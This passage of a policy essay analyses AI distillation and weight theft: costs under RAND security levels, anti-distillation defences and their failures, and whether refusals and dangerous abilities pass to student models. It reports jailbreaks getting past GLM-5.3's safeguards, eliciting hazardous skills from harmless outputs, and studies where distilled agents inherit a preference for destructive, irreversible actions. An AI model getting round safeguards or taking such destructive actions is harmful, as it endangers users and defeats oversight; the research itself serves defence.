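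The US agencies call the $5.6 million figure misleading because it omits "the true cost of the data" that DeepSeek obtained through distillation. If they mean the price DeepSeek paid, the omission is probably small. At $15 per million tokens, DeepSeek would have had to buy about 370 billion tokens to double the figure, nearly as many as Lambert's highest estimate for Moonshot and MiniMax together. The agencies mention only "billions of tokens" for all six companies they accuse, and ten billion would cost $150,000.

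The experiments left out of the $5.6 million figure matter more. If V3's final run used the same share of R&D computing as final runs at the three companies above, the whole effort cost $25 million to $58 million. But the agencies may be referring to what American companies spent to develop the abilities that DeepSeek copied. That sum would be much larger, and it is a good reason not to treat $5.6 million as the cost of reaching V3's level without help.

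### The price of a break-in

RAND gives each class of attacker a staff, a time and a maximum budget for one operation, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint.

| Security level | Size of the attack it should stop | Time | Budget, up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | One person with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 |
| SL2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | $10,000 |
| SL3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | $1 million |
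| SL4 | 100 specialists with a state's support | A year | $10 million |
| SL5 | 1,000 specialists, some years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion |

Each security level should stop the attack in its own row, so beating it takes an attack closer to the one in the row below. A thief may need to spend up to $10 million to steal weights protected at SL3, and perhaps as much as $1 billion at SL4.

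The cost rises so steeply partly because higher levels add independent layers of defence. Suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of getting through any one layer. The chance of getting through all of them is 25% for the two layers at SL3, about 6% for the four at SL4 and 0.4% for the eight at SL5. To improve those odds, the attacker needs better tools and more people for every layer.

The budgets aren't market prices, however. Ten million dollars for 100 people comes to $100,000 each for a year's work, which leaves little for anything but salaries. The attackers in that row already have infrastructure and a state's help. RAND warns that one more operation costs such attackers much less than developing the capability in the first place. A state that has spent $500,000 on a way into the Chrome browser, for example, can use it against several targets. A private company starting from nothing would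 have to pay for all of this itself, unless it found a willing insider.

Theft also takes time. If an operation takes a year, open models may have caught up with today's newest model by the time the attackers get in. Attackers therefore have to aim for lasting access to the company, not a specific model, and take whatever is there when they succeed.

A thief then has to run the model. RAND estimated in 2024 that this costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or $5 per million. A more recent post on the forum LessWrong, *I'm guessing Opus 4.8 to be based on the same pretrain*, estimates Anthropic's gross margin on API prices at 83 to 89%. At a price of $15 per million tokens, Anthropic's own cost would be $1.65 to $2.55. A thief who ran the model as efficiently could generate 400 billion tokens for $0.7 million to $1 million, instead of buying them for $6 million. The saving of about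 $5 million wouldn't cover a $10 million break-in. Theft makes sense only for someone who wants something the API doesn't sell, or who would otherwise have to train a model. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris in 2024 that stolen weights let a thief bypass "at least hundreds of millions of dollars" of development.

### The choice from a rival's side

| | Distillation | Theft | Independent training |
|---|---|---|---|
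| Money | A few million dollars for answers, plus most of a normal research budget | From almost nothing to $1 billion for an attempt, plus the cost of running the model | Tens of millions of dollars for a follower's final run, billions a year at the frontier |
| Time | Weeks or months to collect answers, then months of training | Months to years | Months for a final run, after long experimentation |
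| Computing | Enough for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and experiments | Enough to run the model | The most of the three |
| Skill | Choosing data and training on them | Intrusion or recruiting insiders, then running an unfamiliar model | Every part of model development |
| Risk | Bans, lawsuits, data that make the student worse | Prosecution, sanctions, exposure, failed attempts | Failed training runs |

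Combining these costs requires an allowance for failure. Let $A$ be the cost of one attempt, $p$ its chance of success, $P$ the expected penalty for each attempt, and $U$ the cost of turning the result into a usable model. The expected cost is then

$$C=\frac{A+P}{p}+U$$

If each attempt has a 50% chance of success, succeeding takes two attempts on average, so the formula divides by $p$. The expected penalty is the chance of getting caught multiplied by the loss, so a 20% chance of losing $100 million in business counts as $20 million.

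Suppose a company about the size of MiniMax wants a model close to the best one on sale. The next table assumes it would spend $100 million on its own computing if it distils and $300 million if it doesn't, in line with Epoch AI's weak guess that distillation cuts this spending several-fold. The penalties and the chances of success are also assumptions, because nobody has measured them.

| Route | $A$ | $P$ | $p$ | $U$ | Expected cost |
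|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | $10 million | $1 million | 80% | $100 million | $114 million |
| Theft from a company at SL3 | $10 million | $20 million | 50% | $20 million | $80 million |
| Theft from a company at SL4 | $1 billion | $20 million | 50% | $20 million | $2.06 billion |
| Independent training | $300 million | None | 80% | None | $375 million |

On these numbers, theft is the company's cheapest option against a victim at SL3, but distillation is cheaper at SL4. Theft becomes more expensive than distillation once an attempt costs more than about $27 million, which is well below RAND's maximum for the strongest attackers. Above about $158 million per attempt, independent training is also cheaper than theft.

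Theft is cheaper than distillation at SL3, but changing one assumption can reverse that. If the chance of losing that $100 million is 40% instead of 20%, theft costs $120 million and distillation is cheaper. Distillation is also cheaper if a free base model cuts the company's own computing costs to $50 million, because distillation then costs $64 million in total. But if a government steals the model and hands over the file, the company pays only the $20 million to put the model to use.

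The token price is the easiest of these figures to calculate, but it hardly affects the ranking. Adding $12 million to the distiller's bill, which would triple even the $6 million estimate, raises its expected cost by only $15 million. Distillation's advantage over independent training depends much more on how much computing it saves, and the evidence for that is poor. If distillation saved no computing, independent training would cost $125 million on the same assumptions, and the two would cost nearly the same.

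The formula also treats the results as equally valuable, although the company could sell a distilled model openly but would have to hide a stolen one. A distiller has no chance of copying a model that isn't on sale, whatever its budget.

### Using more than one route

Developers can use more than one route. Chinese companies already combine distillation with their own training, and they have little reason not to, because distillation adds a few per cent to their research budgets.

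Stolen research methods may complement distillation better than a stolen model would, although a stolen model can serve as a teacher. A distiller gets training examples from the API but learns little about how the leader ran its experiments, which use most of its computing. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, from 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival whose methods are a year out of date needs nearly three times as much computing for the same result.

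Methods can also be much cheaper to steal than weights, because one person can explain them in a conversation. The experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought that even the least capable attackers could obtain methods through former employees or by tricking current ones. A company that spends $141 million a year on research computing could easily gain more from knowing which experiments to skip than from all the Claude tokens it collected.

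## Can a model's outputs be made hard to learn from, or traceable?

A developer who wants to keep selling a model can try to make its answers less useful for training, mark them so that copying leaves evidence, or identify customers who are distilling it. Making answers less useful for training has worked poorly in tests against distillers who adapt, and it often makes the product worse for honest customers. Marks can show that a rival trained on the model's text, but only after the training has happened. Detecting distillers has little effect on honest customers when it is accurate, but resellers make accurate detection hard.

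### Hiding the reasoning

OpenAI and Anthropic give customers summaries of their models' reasoning instead of the full traces. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) describes two further measures that became public when source code from Claude Code leaked. One summarised the agent's reasoning between its actions. The other added descriptions of invented tools to the model's instructions, presumably so that a student model would learn to use tools that don't exist.

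*DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) tested nine ways of changing a teacher's answers. The teacher was a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, and the student was a Qwen model with 7 billion, trained on the teacher's answers to 10,000 prompts. The table gives the strongest version of each method.

| Change to the answers | Student's maths score | Student's coding score | Relative fall in the teacher's own maths score |
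|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | None |
| Paraphrasing as freely as possible | 69.4% | 90.2% | 8% |
| Replacing 30% of answers with wrong ones | 66.6% | 93.9% | 24% |
| Cutting answers off at 512 tokens | 64.4% | 93.3% | 13% |
| Removing the working | 31.4% | 93.9% | 84% |

Removing the working was the only change that did much damage to the student's performance, and it did so only in maths. The student ended up worse at maths than before the training, probably because the bare answers taught it to skip steps. Its coding suffered little, which Jiang suggests is because a program already contains the reasoning that solves the problem.

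These results may understate the defences' strength. Jiang deliberately chose a capable student, and if it could already solve most of the problems, even a good defence would hardly lower its score. The results may also overstate the defences' strength, because Jiang's distiller asked each question once and trained on every answer. A more careful distiller could check the answers and discard the wrong ones.

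The teacher's own maths score fell from 78.4% to 12.6%, which is odd because deleting the working from a finished solution shouldn't change the answer. Companies that hide reasoning let the model finish it and then return the same answer, so their customers lose much less than Jiang's figure implies, mainly the chance to check how the model got there.

A summary may not protect a model's reasoning much. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, point out that earlier studies tested students straight after fine-tuning, whereas a real rival would then use reinforcement learning. They used a weak open model to reconstruct approximate reasoning from summaries and answers, then trained a student with 3 billion parameters on that reasoning. In a test with an open teacher, this student did worse after fine-tuning than one trained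 on the full traces, but the two were about equal after reinforcement learning.

The team got similar final results with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini, whose full traces it had obtained through a separate flaw that it reported to the companies. Its attack on Gemini Flash 3.6 also helped a student, but the team had no full Gemini traces for comparison. The reconstructed reasoning only has to show the student some way of solving problems it can't yet solve, even if that differs from the original reasoning. Reinforcement learning then makes the student reliable. This is the cold-start effect that Lambert and Thompson described.

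All the student models were small and all the problems were mathematical, so nobody knows how well this works for a frontier model doing long coding tasks. Summaries also make distillers do extra work and, according to Javaheri and colleagues, help stop models from leaking passwords they have memorised.

### Choosing tokens that teach badly

In *Antidistillation Sampling*, Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025) wanted to leave the reasoning visible but make it bad training data. Their method uses a proxy, a small model that stands in for the unknown student. The developer calculates which change to the proxy's weights would most quickly worsen its performance on, say, maths problems, then copies the proxy and moves the copy's weights a small step $\epsilon$ in that direction.

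At each point in an answer, the two copies give every possible next token $i$ a probability. The teacher uses both to adjust its own choice:

$$\hat\Delta_i=\frac{\log p_i^{\text{damaged}}-\log p_i^{\text{proxy}}}{\epsilon}\qquad\qquad q_i=\frac{1}{Z}\exp\left(\frac{\log p_i^{\text{teacher}}}{T}+\lambda\hat\Delta_i\right)$$

If $\hat\Delta_i$ is positive, the damaged copy assigns the token a higher probability than the healthy copy does, so training on that token would move a student's weights towards the damage. $T$ is the temperature, $\lambda$ sets the strength of the defence, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1.

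In the earlier example, the teacher continued "The cat sat on the" with "mat" 87% of the time, "sofa" 12% and "roof" 2%. If $\lambda\hat\Delta_i$ is 1.5 for "sofa" and 0 for the other two, the probabilities become 62%, 37% and 1%. Readers still get a sensible sentence, but "sofa" now appears three times as often.

Savani and colleagues tested antidistillation sampling with a 7B teacher and a 3B student from a different family than the proxy. They compared it with raising the temperature, which also degrades the traces. When the traces were bad enough that training on them left the student below its original score, the teacher's accuracy was 70% with antidistillation sampling and 20% with a higher temperature alone.

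That is still a large loss for a paying customer, and accuracy doesn't measure all of it. Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation*, found traces that switched language or broke down into meaningless fragments before reaching the right answer. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) also describes loops of repeated tokens, which make the defence easy to notice.

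The method also needs extra computing, because both copies of the proxy have to run for every token. In the original experiment, two 3B models ran alongside a 7B teacher, which nearly doubled the work. The relative increase would be much smaller for a frontier teacher with a small proxy. Dao and colleagues avoid running a proxy by training a small add-on into the teacher beforehand, with penalties for unnatural text. They report that students learn much less from this teacher and that the teacher performs almost as well as before.

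### What the distiller can afford

Whether antidistillation sampling works depends on what the tester allows the distiller to do. Libon and colleagues describe a distiller by its query budget (how many answers it can buy), its data budget (how many different questions it has) and the API's features. They repeated the original experiment with the same models and 5,231 maths questions. They tried five strengths of the defence, all of which left the teacher at least 70% accurate.

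| What the distiller can do | Result |
|---|---|
| Buy one answer per question and train on it unchanged | At the stronger settings, the student does worse than before distillation |
| Clean the answers before training | The student improves on its original score at all five strengths |
| Also buy at least twice as many answers as it has questions | At the three weakest strengths, the student does almost as well as with no defence |
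| Also write the first word of the teacher's answer | With the larger budgets, the student almost fully recovers at all five strengths |

Some APIs let customers write the start of the model's answer, but Anthropic has removed this feature from its models since Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

In the original test, the distiller asked each question only once. But even an honest customer has to ask again when the defence spoils an answer. If 70% of answers are right and each attempt is independent, getting a right one takes 1.4 attempts on average. Libon and colleagues argue that a tester should allow the distiller at least as many attempts as an honest customer needs. With that many attempts, the student model recovered almost completely at the defence's stronger settings.

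The defence then mainly makes distillation slightly more expensive. Doubling the purchases that Lambert attributed to Moonshot and MiniMax would add only a few million dollars.

Training the student with reinforcement learning weakens the defence further. Javaheri and colleagues tested the defence at strengths that lowered the teacher's score by 10%, 30% and 86%. At the two lower strengths, the students were almost as good after reinforcement learning as one trained on clean traces. The damage lasted only at the highest strength, and few customers would pay for a teacher made that much worse.

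### Rewriting the traces

Another option is to have a second model rewrite the teacher's reasoning after the teacher finishes its answer. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) describes a mild version that keeps the information in the trace but removes the teacher's remarks to itself and puts each conclusion before the steps that lead to it.

Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, consider that version's effect limited. They had OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b rewrite each trace to keep its answer and meaning but make it worse for training. They improved the instructions by trying many versions on proxy students. The best instructions cut students' accuracy by up to 61.3% and left it below 20% on two maths tests. The 7B teacher's accuracy rose, by about 22%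 on the harder test, because the rewriting model corrected some of its mistakes.

The defence improved the product, but its rewriting model was 17 times as large as the teacher. A frontier developer rarely has a much stronger model to correct its best one. It would also have to pay for a second model to process every trace, and customers would wait longer for answers.

Ma's team wrote traces that stayed correct and preserved the original meaning, at least by its own standards, but still harmed the students. This counts against Jiang's suggestion, drawn from the failure of paraphrasing, that an answer changed in this way stays useful for training. The results probably differ because Jiang's paraphrasing model was only meant to reword the answer, while Ma's team had selected its instructions for the harm they did.

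Paraphrasing the rewritten traces made the students even worse. But Ma and colleagues measured the students after fine-tuning, without the reinforcement learning that undid weaker versions of antidistillation sampling. Trace rewriting is promising but unproven until someone tests it with reinforcement learning on larger models.

### Giving suspects worse answers

The NSA, CISA and FBI advise American companies to "subtly alter responses" for suspected distillers. Honest customers would lose nothing if the companies could identify distillers reliably, but this is difficult because distillers are rare.

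Suppose a company has a million accounts, 1,000 of which belong to distillers. Its detector catches 90% of the distillers and wrongly flags 1% of the other accounts. It flags 900 distillers and 9,990 honest customers, so about 92% of the accounts that get altered answers belong to honest customers. For nine in ten flagged accounts to belong to distillers, the detector would have to flag no more than about one honest customer in 10,000.

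Altered answers can also harm users without their knowledge. A user whose account the company closes by mistake can complain, but one who gets a subtly wrong answer may put it into a program or a medical decision. Resellers make this worse, because one flagged account may serve many ordinary people as well as a distiller. A company could limit the harm by changing only the reasoning and keeping the final answer correct, but it would then depend on methods such as Ma's.

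Distillers can check answers for tampering, and the accused companies reportedly do so already. Checking takes work, and a company that can't trust its data may buy less of it. But a distiller who finds altered answers also learns which accounts to replace.

A developer that withholds one subject from nearly everyone doesn't need to identify distillers. Javaheri and colleagues mention that Claude Fable 5's refusal to answer certain cybersecurity questions reportedly stopped a rival that wanted to train on its answers. Customers with a good reason to ask those questions don't get answers either, so withholding a subject makes sense only where the danger is high.

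### Marks that survive training

A watermark is a hidden pattern in a model's text. In a common version, a secret rule marks half of the vocabulary at each step, and the model slightly favours the marked tokens. Readers don't notice, but anyone who knows the rule can detect the watermark by counting the marked tokens. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) reports that a model fine-tuned on watermarked text picks up some of the same preference.

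*How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) describes how to test whether a student model was trained on watermarked text. The tester feeds watermarked text to the suspected student and records the token it predicts as most likely at each position. If the student never trained on watermarked text, each prediction should have an even chance of being a marked token. The tester leaves out repeated phrases because the student could be copying them from earlier in the same text.

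With $n$ predictions, of which $s$ are marked, the result is

$$z=\frac{s-n/2}{\sqrt{n/4}}$$

Suppose the tester finds 5,200 marked tokens among 10,000 predictions. An innocent model would produce 5,000 on average, with a typical deviation of 50:

$$z=\frac{5{,}200-5{,}000}{50}=4$$

An innocent model would get a result this high only about once in 30,000 tests.

Paraphrasing can replace many of the marked tokens before the student sees them. If it halves the excess, the tester finds only 5,100, and $z$ drops to 2. A model that never trained on the watermarked text would score at least that high about once in 44 tests, which is much too often to justify a public accusation. The tester would need 40,000 predictions to bring $z$ back to 4. Filtering out some of the watermarked text, or mixing it with text from other sources, can weaken the preference in the same way. Javaheri and colleagues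 note that watermarks based on subtle patterns often break when somebody rephrases the text.

The developer could favour marked tokens more strongly, but this can make the answers worse. Ma and colleagues compared several kinds of mark, using 20 test questions for each detection attempt. In the student columns, the first number is how often they detected the mark in a student trained on marked text, and the number in brackets is how often they falsely detected it in a model that hadn't trained on marked text.

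| Mark | Teacher's accuracy | Llama 8B student | Llama 3B student | Qwen 1.5B student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.8% | | | |
| Replacing words with synonyms | 88.8% | 100% (100%) | 100% (100%) | 100% (99%) |
| Favouring marked tokens | 71.2% | 0% (0%) | 0% (1%) | 88% (0%) |
| Secret association in a tenth of the traces | 91.0% | 100% (2%) | 99% (0%) | 100% (0%) |

The synonym test was useless because it accused nearly every model. Favouring marked tokens lowered the teacher's accuracy by more than 17 points, and the mark didn't show up in either Llama student. (Twenty answers may simply contain too few tokens for a statistical test.)

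The last row shows the team's own method. The rewriting model inserts a statement that links a secret trigger to a particular response, and the tester later checks whether the student gives that response to the trigger. In the experiments by Mansurov's team, triggered refusals hardly passed to students through text, but those students had trained on answers to ordinary prompts, which didn't contain the refusals. With this method, a tenth of the training examples contain the association, so the student has many chances to learn it.

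This mark survived paraphrasing, which made it easier to detect, and a filter that deleted parts of every trace. Both attempts at removal made the students worse at maths. However, Ma's team assumed that the distiller used only one teacher and didn't know what the secret association looked like. A distiller who found the pattern could delete only the statements containing it.

If each company chose its own secret association, the mark would also identify the teacher. Identifying the teacher is much harder without a mark. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* calls detection difficult for unmarked text in the most realistic cases, so a company can't easily prove that someone trained on answers it sold before it began marking them.

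A clear result can show that marked text was in the student's training data, but not who bought that text, since the student's developer could have got it second-hand. The statistical test also needs the student's predictions at each position, which are easy to get from an open model like Kimi K3 but not from most closed APIs.

### Catching the customer

Developers can also try to identify who is distilling a model, without changing its answers. Anthropic used payment methods, timing and related internet addresses to trace the campaigns it reported in February 2026. It has built classifiers to detect coordinated accounts and prompts designed to draw out reasoning. It also checks educational accounts, security researchers and start-ups more strictly, because distillers most often used those routes to set up false accounts. These checks mean more paperwork for real students and small companies.

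The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend comparing what customers pay with how much they use. A personal subscription that produces as much traffic as a company deserves a closer look.

Per-account limits don't help much against a distiller with thousands of accounts. The 24,000 accounts in Anthropic's February report averaged about 670 exchanges each. Over three months, that would be about seven a day, fewer than many programmers send. Usage varied widely, though. Moonshot had only hundreds of accounts for its 3.4 million exchanges, which would be about 6,800 per account if it had 500. Tighter limits would have forced Moonshot to open more accounts, at some cost, but would hardly have affected a distiller that spread its traffic more thinly.

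The pattern across accounts is better evidence of distillation than the volume of any one account, but Anthropic's search for variations on one request could also flag honest customers. A business that uses Claude to sort complaints, for example, sends thousands of nearly identical requests. Distinguishing such a business from one distilling the model takes other evidence, such as payment details. Anthropic's announcement gives no error rates for its classifiers.

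Detection can also come too late, because banning an account doesn't remove the answers a distiller has already saved. Javaheri and colleagues think existing systems that compare many requests mostly find distillation in hindsight. Anthropic caught MiniMax while its campaign was still running, but MiniMax still got millions of answers.

Safeguards may have improved since then, but the source who partly blamed them for the delay of GLM-5.5 didn't say which ones worked. It could have been detection, altered answers or something the companies haven't made public.

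Cloud platforms and resellers remain the largest gap in detecting distillers, because each company sees only part of a campaign. Matching a cloud company's customer records with the prompts would reveal more distillers, but it would weaken a privacy promise that matters to hospitals, banks and other honest customers.

Companies can share some evidence, such as payment details and internet addresses linked to earlier campaigns, without sharing prompts. Anthropic already passes technical indicators to other AI developers, cloud companies and the authorities. It says partners who had seen the same actors on their own platforms helped confirm some of its attributions. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the White House also plans to share information about foreign distillation attempts with American AI companies and help them coordinate.

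## Do dangerous abilities and safety training pass to the student?

Capability thresholds concern a few specific abilities, such as helping with biological weapons or hacking, and a student's average score on maths and coding tests is a poor measure of these. A student could match its teacher on most benchmarks but lack the ability that made the teacher dangerous. It could also have that ability without the training that makes the teacher refuse to use it.

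American developers mostly warn that distilled models lack the safety training of their source. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that illicitly distilled models are "unlikely to retain" its safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum wrote that distilled models keep strong coding abilities but learn "little, if any" of their source's safety training. Neither published test results to support its claim.

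### Why refusals tend to stay behind

The claim makes sense given how distillation works. A distiller who wants coding skill has no reason to ask Claude for help with a weapon, so few or none of Claude's refusals will enter the student's training data. The distiller will probably throw out any that do, since they are useless for that purpose. This fits the experiments by Mansurov's team, in which triggered refusals hardly passed to students through text on other subjects.

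Classifiers and monitoring can't pass to a student at all, because they aren't part of the model.

A developer can still deliberately train a student to copy a teacher's caution. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek probably collected replies from Claude that would pass censorship, to train its own models to steer away from political subjects. A developer could presumably use the same method for questions about weapons.

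Training on harmless answers doesn't necessarily destroy the refusals a student already has. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two small chat models on harmless answers from unaltered copies of themselves. The share of harmful requests the models complied with rose from 1% to 2% for one and from 4% to 6% for the other. So whether a distilled model refuses probably depends more on the student's developer than on the teacher.

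### What tests of Chinese models show

Z.AI is one of the six companies that the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse of distilling American models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) tested the company's model on 30 openly malicious hacking requests. The model refused most of them, even when testers used public jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals). It never refused in ten other tasks, which involved turning known flaws into working attacks but had no openly malicious framing. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models, but less often than the other Chinese models.

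GLM-5.2 therefore has some safeguards, though they have large gaps. Z.AI may have added them itself, so the Forum could still be right about how little a student learns from its teacher.

Z.AI took more precautions with GLM-5.3, launched in August 2026. Baptista and Chen report that the company described systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. However, the security firm Irregular found that the model refused none of its offensive tasks, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same attempts failed on Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano's team works for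 Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with Z.AI. Claude's safeguards include separate classifiers, so the comparison doesn't show how much caution each model learned in training.

These results support the American companies' description of the models better than their claim that distillation is the cause. Nobody has compared distilled Chinese models with similar ones that aren't distilled, which would be hard because the accused companies include most of China's leading developers. A simpler explanation for much of the problem is that these companies publish their weights, so anyone can remove a model's refusals, whether or not its developer used distillation. CAISI makes this point about its own tests, which measured only how easily someone could misuse the model through prompts.

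### Learning a dangerous skill from harmless answers

A distiller might gain a dangerous ability without ever asking a dangerous question. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, tested this in one hazardous field of science. They collected Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to harmless questions from a related area. With these they fine-tuned four open models, in versions whose refusals had already been removed, and scored the results on eight harmful tasks. They measured how much of the gap between student and teacher the training had closed:

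$$\text{share recovered}=\frac{\text{student after}-\text{student before}}{\text{teacher}-\text{student before}}$$

The teacher's score came from Claude with its refusals bypassed. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters recovered about 39% of the gap, and one with 8 billion recovered about 25%. Training on textbooks, or on answers the student had written itself, helped little or not at all, so Claude's answers evidently contributed something a distiller couldn't easily get elsewhere. The students also kept answering harmful questions after learning from a model that refuses them, which is further evidence that refusals don't pass to the student.

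The same Llama model improved more when trained on answers from a stronger teacher, the newer Claude 4 Opus. It recovered 71% of the gap between its original score and the older Claude's score, not the newer Claude's. For example, if the student scored 20 before training and the older Claude scored 70, recovering 71% of the gap would bring the student to 55.5. If the newer Claude scored 90, the student would have closed only 51% of the gap to its actual teacher. It would still be much more capable than before, which matters more for safety than its distance from the teacher.

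Kaunismaa and colleagues also estimated how much the safeguards helped. Training on harmful answers recovered 51% of the gap, compared with 34% for a comparable set of harmless ones, so withholding the harmful answers cut the gain by about a third. But the newer model's harmless answers helped the student more than the older model's harmful ones. A developer that improves its model but not its filters may give distillers more help each year.

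One experimental classifier system was so strict that it refused more than 99.9% of the team's harmless questions, which would make it nearly useless to honest scientists in the field. The team still got a similar gain from that system with a different set of harmless questions. However, answers from less closely related subjects helped the students much less, so a developer might need to restrict only a narrow area of ordinary science.

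The percentages are a rough guide to danger. Another language model graded the answers, and it agreed with human experts 88% of the time about which of two answers was better but caught only about half of the mistakes the team had planted in good answers. A single mistake can make instructions in this field useless, so a student that has closed 39% of the gap in scores may provide much less than 39% of the practical help.

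### Hacking ability

Filtering is even harder in computer security, because someone who finds a flaw in a program can either fix it or exploit it, and Anthropic wants defenders to be able to scan their own code with Claude.

Models from the accused companies have become fairly good at hacking. CAISI put GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, at about the level of Claude Opus 4.6 from February. Lebovic found that a Qwen model that can run on a laptop when compressed beat Opus 4.6 in some security tests. GLM-5.3 is stronger still. AsiaOne reports that in Anthropic's tests it produced working attacks in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos, which Anthropic had restricted because of its hacking ability.

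GLM-5.3 still struggled with longer attacks. It completed three of Irregular's 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate, slightly different test. CAISI estimates that GLM-5.3 is around four months behind the leading American models in hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch AI's hacking index and finds a longer lag.

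Distillation may have contributed less to GLM-5.3's hacking ability than the accusations suggest. Only selected organisations could use Mythos Preview, the first model with this level of ability, so Z.AI would have struggled to buy its answers. Claude Fable 5 was on general sale but refused certain security questions. GPT-5.5, which made a similar jump in hacking, was also on sale and could have been a teacher. But Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.AI also let GLM-5.3 practise security tasks in controlled environments. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reports that the company calls the model's hacking abilities "emergent", which suggests that they grew partly out of general coding skill.

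The Decoder suggested that Claude's filters explain Kimi K3's weak hacking results in July. If so, the filters delayed Chinese developers only briefly, because a Z.AI model scored close to Mythos on Anthropic's test a month later. A program can check whether an attack works, so a developer with a good coding model can use reinforcement learning to teach it skills that no teacher model would demonstrate.

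### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student model can also pick up traits from text that shows no visible sign of them. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues gave a teacher model a preference, such as a liking for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. A student trained on the numbers picked up the preference, although the numbers had nothing to do with owls. The researchers called this subliminal learning and found it mainly when the teacher and student shared a base model.

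A shared base may matter because the teacher and student start from the same weights. When the student is trained to imitate a teacher that has since been changed, its weights are pulled in the same direction as the teacher's moved, even if the training task is unrelated to that change. This can alter the student's other behaviour too. A model with different starting weights can learn to produce the same text through quite different weight changes.

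König and colleagues measured how much of a teacher's loss of refusals passes to a student in this way. They weakened each teacher's refusals by altering its internal activations while it ran, then trained a copy of the original model on the teacher's answers to harmless prompts. The table shows how many of 100 harmful requests each teacher and student complied with. The last column gives the share of the teacher's change that reached the student, after allowing for the small effect of ordinary fine-tuning.

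| Model | How much the team weakened the teacher | Teacher | Student | Share passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B | Moderately | 45% | 5% | 7% |
| Llama 2, 7B | Strongly | 94% | 25% | 25% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | Moderately | 59% | 25% | 35% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | Strongly | 92% | 60% | 61% |

The Llama student kept most of its refusals until its teacher had lost nearly all of its own, while the Qwen student changed more steadily. Both models are small, and one language model judged all the answers.

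Agents can also pass on unsafe behavior through training data that doesn't mention it. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained a teacher to prefer destructive actions such as deleting an account. They had the teacher plan harmless tasks and discarded every plan that mentioned deletion or anything like it. They then trained a student on the remaining plans and gave it ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file that could be archived or reported instead of deleted.

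The student chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of trials, compared with 1.2% for the same model without this training. Part of that increase came from the fine-tuning itself, since a control student, whose teacher had learned reversible actions in the same format, chose a destructive action first in 6.9% of trials. In a simulation that carried out each model's actions over several turns, the student permanently destroyed something in 33.9% of attempts, compared with 6.4% for the model without this training and 11.2% for the control student.

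The size of the effect is very uncertain. Three training runs of the same experiment gave 8.8%, 37.8% and 59.8%. Dang and colleagues reported larger effects in an earlier version with fewer tasks. Their test on more realistic computer work produced too few cases to rule out chance. The students mostly obeyed when a task explicitly forbade destruction.

A language model reviewed 1,200 filtered plans and found only one that mentioned destruction. Removing that plan didn't reduce the average effect. Dang's team couldn't identify what carried the preference. The filter itself may have left a pattern, because it removed many of the destructive teacher's plans and almost none of the other teachers'.

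If a rival, such as a Chinese developer, distils Claude into a model with a different base, that model is unlikely to pick up Claude's caution or any hidden flaws this way. When Dang and colleagues used a Llama teacher and a Qwen student, destructive choices rose by 9 points instead of 34, and in one of the three runs they fell. The risk is greater for developers that distil between copies of their own model, as Xiaomi does with its specialists, and for people who train one version of a popular open model on the outputs of another. Someone who removes the refusals from an open model could pass on part of that change through data that looks harmless.

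### What output filters can hold back

Filters work best when few honest customers need the answers and a rival can't easily teach its model the skill through reinforcement learning. Weapons-related science comes closest to meeting both conditions. A computer can't readily check whether a laboratory procedure would work, so reinforcement learning can't replace a knowledgeable teacher as well as it can in coding. Even in this field, filters only reduce what a distiller learns, and the results of Kaunismaa and colleagues suggest that the reduction is modest and that better teacher models can cancel it out.

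Filters can withhold finished hacking attacks, but they can't withhold the coding skill behind them without ruining the product. Filtering may keep the most advanced techniques from distillers for some months. The example of GLM-5.3 suggests that a capable developer can then close much of the gap through practice.

Filters do almost nothing to stop a student model from learning general reasoning, long autonomous work or AI research skills. Customers pay for these abilities, and harmless requests often use them as fully as harmful ones.

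## Should access to a dangerous model be guarded like its weights?

Besides filtering a model's answers, a developer can restrict who uses it. Companies usually secure the weights and treat the API as a product. But if a rival can copy a dangerous ability by querying the API, there is a case for treating control over access as part of the model's security. The developer would then expand access in stages and keep its most dangerous models at the stages with fewer users.

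| Who can use the model | What a distiller can collect |
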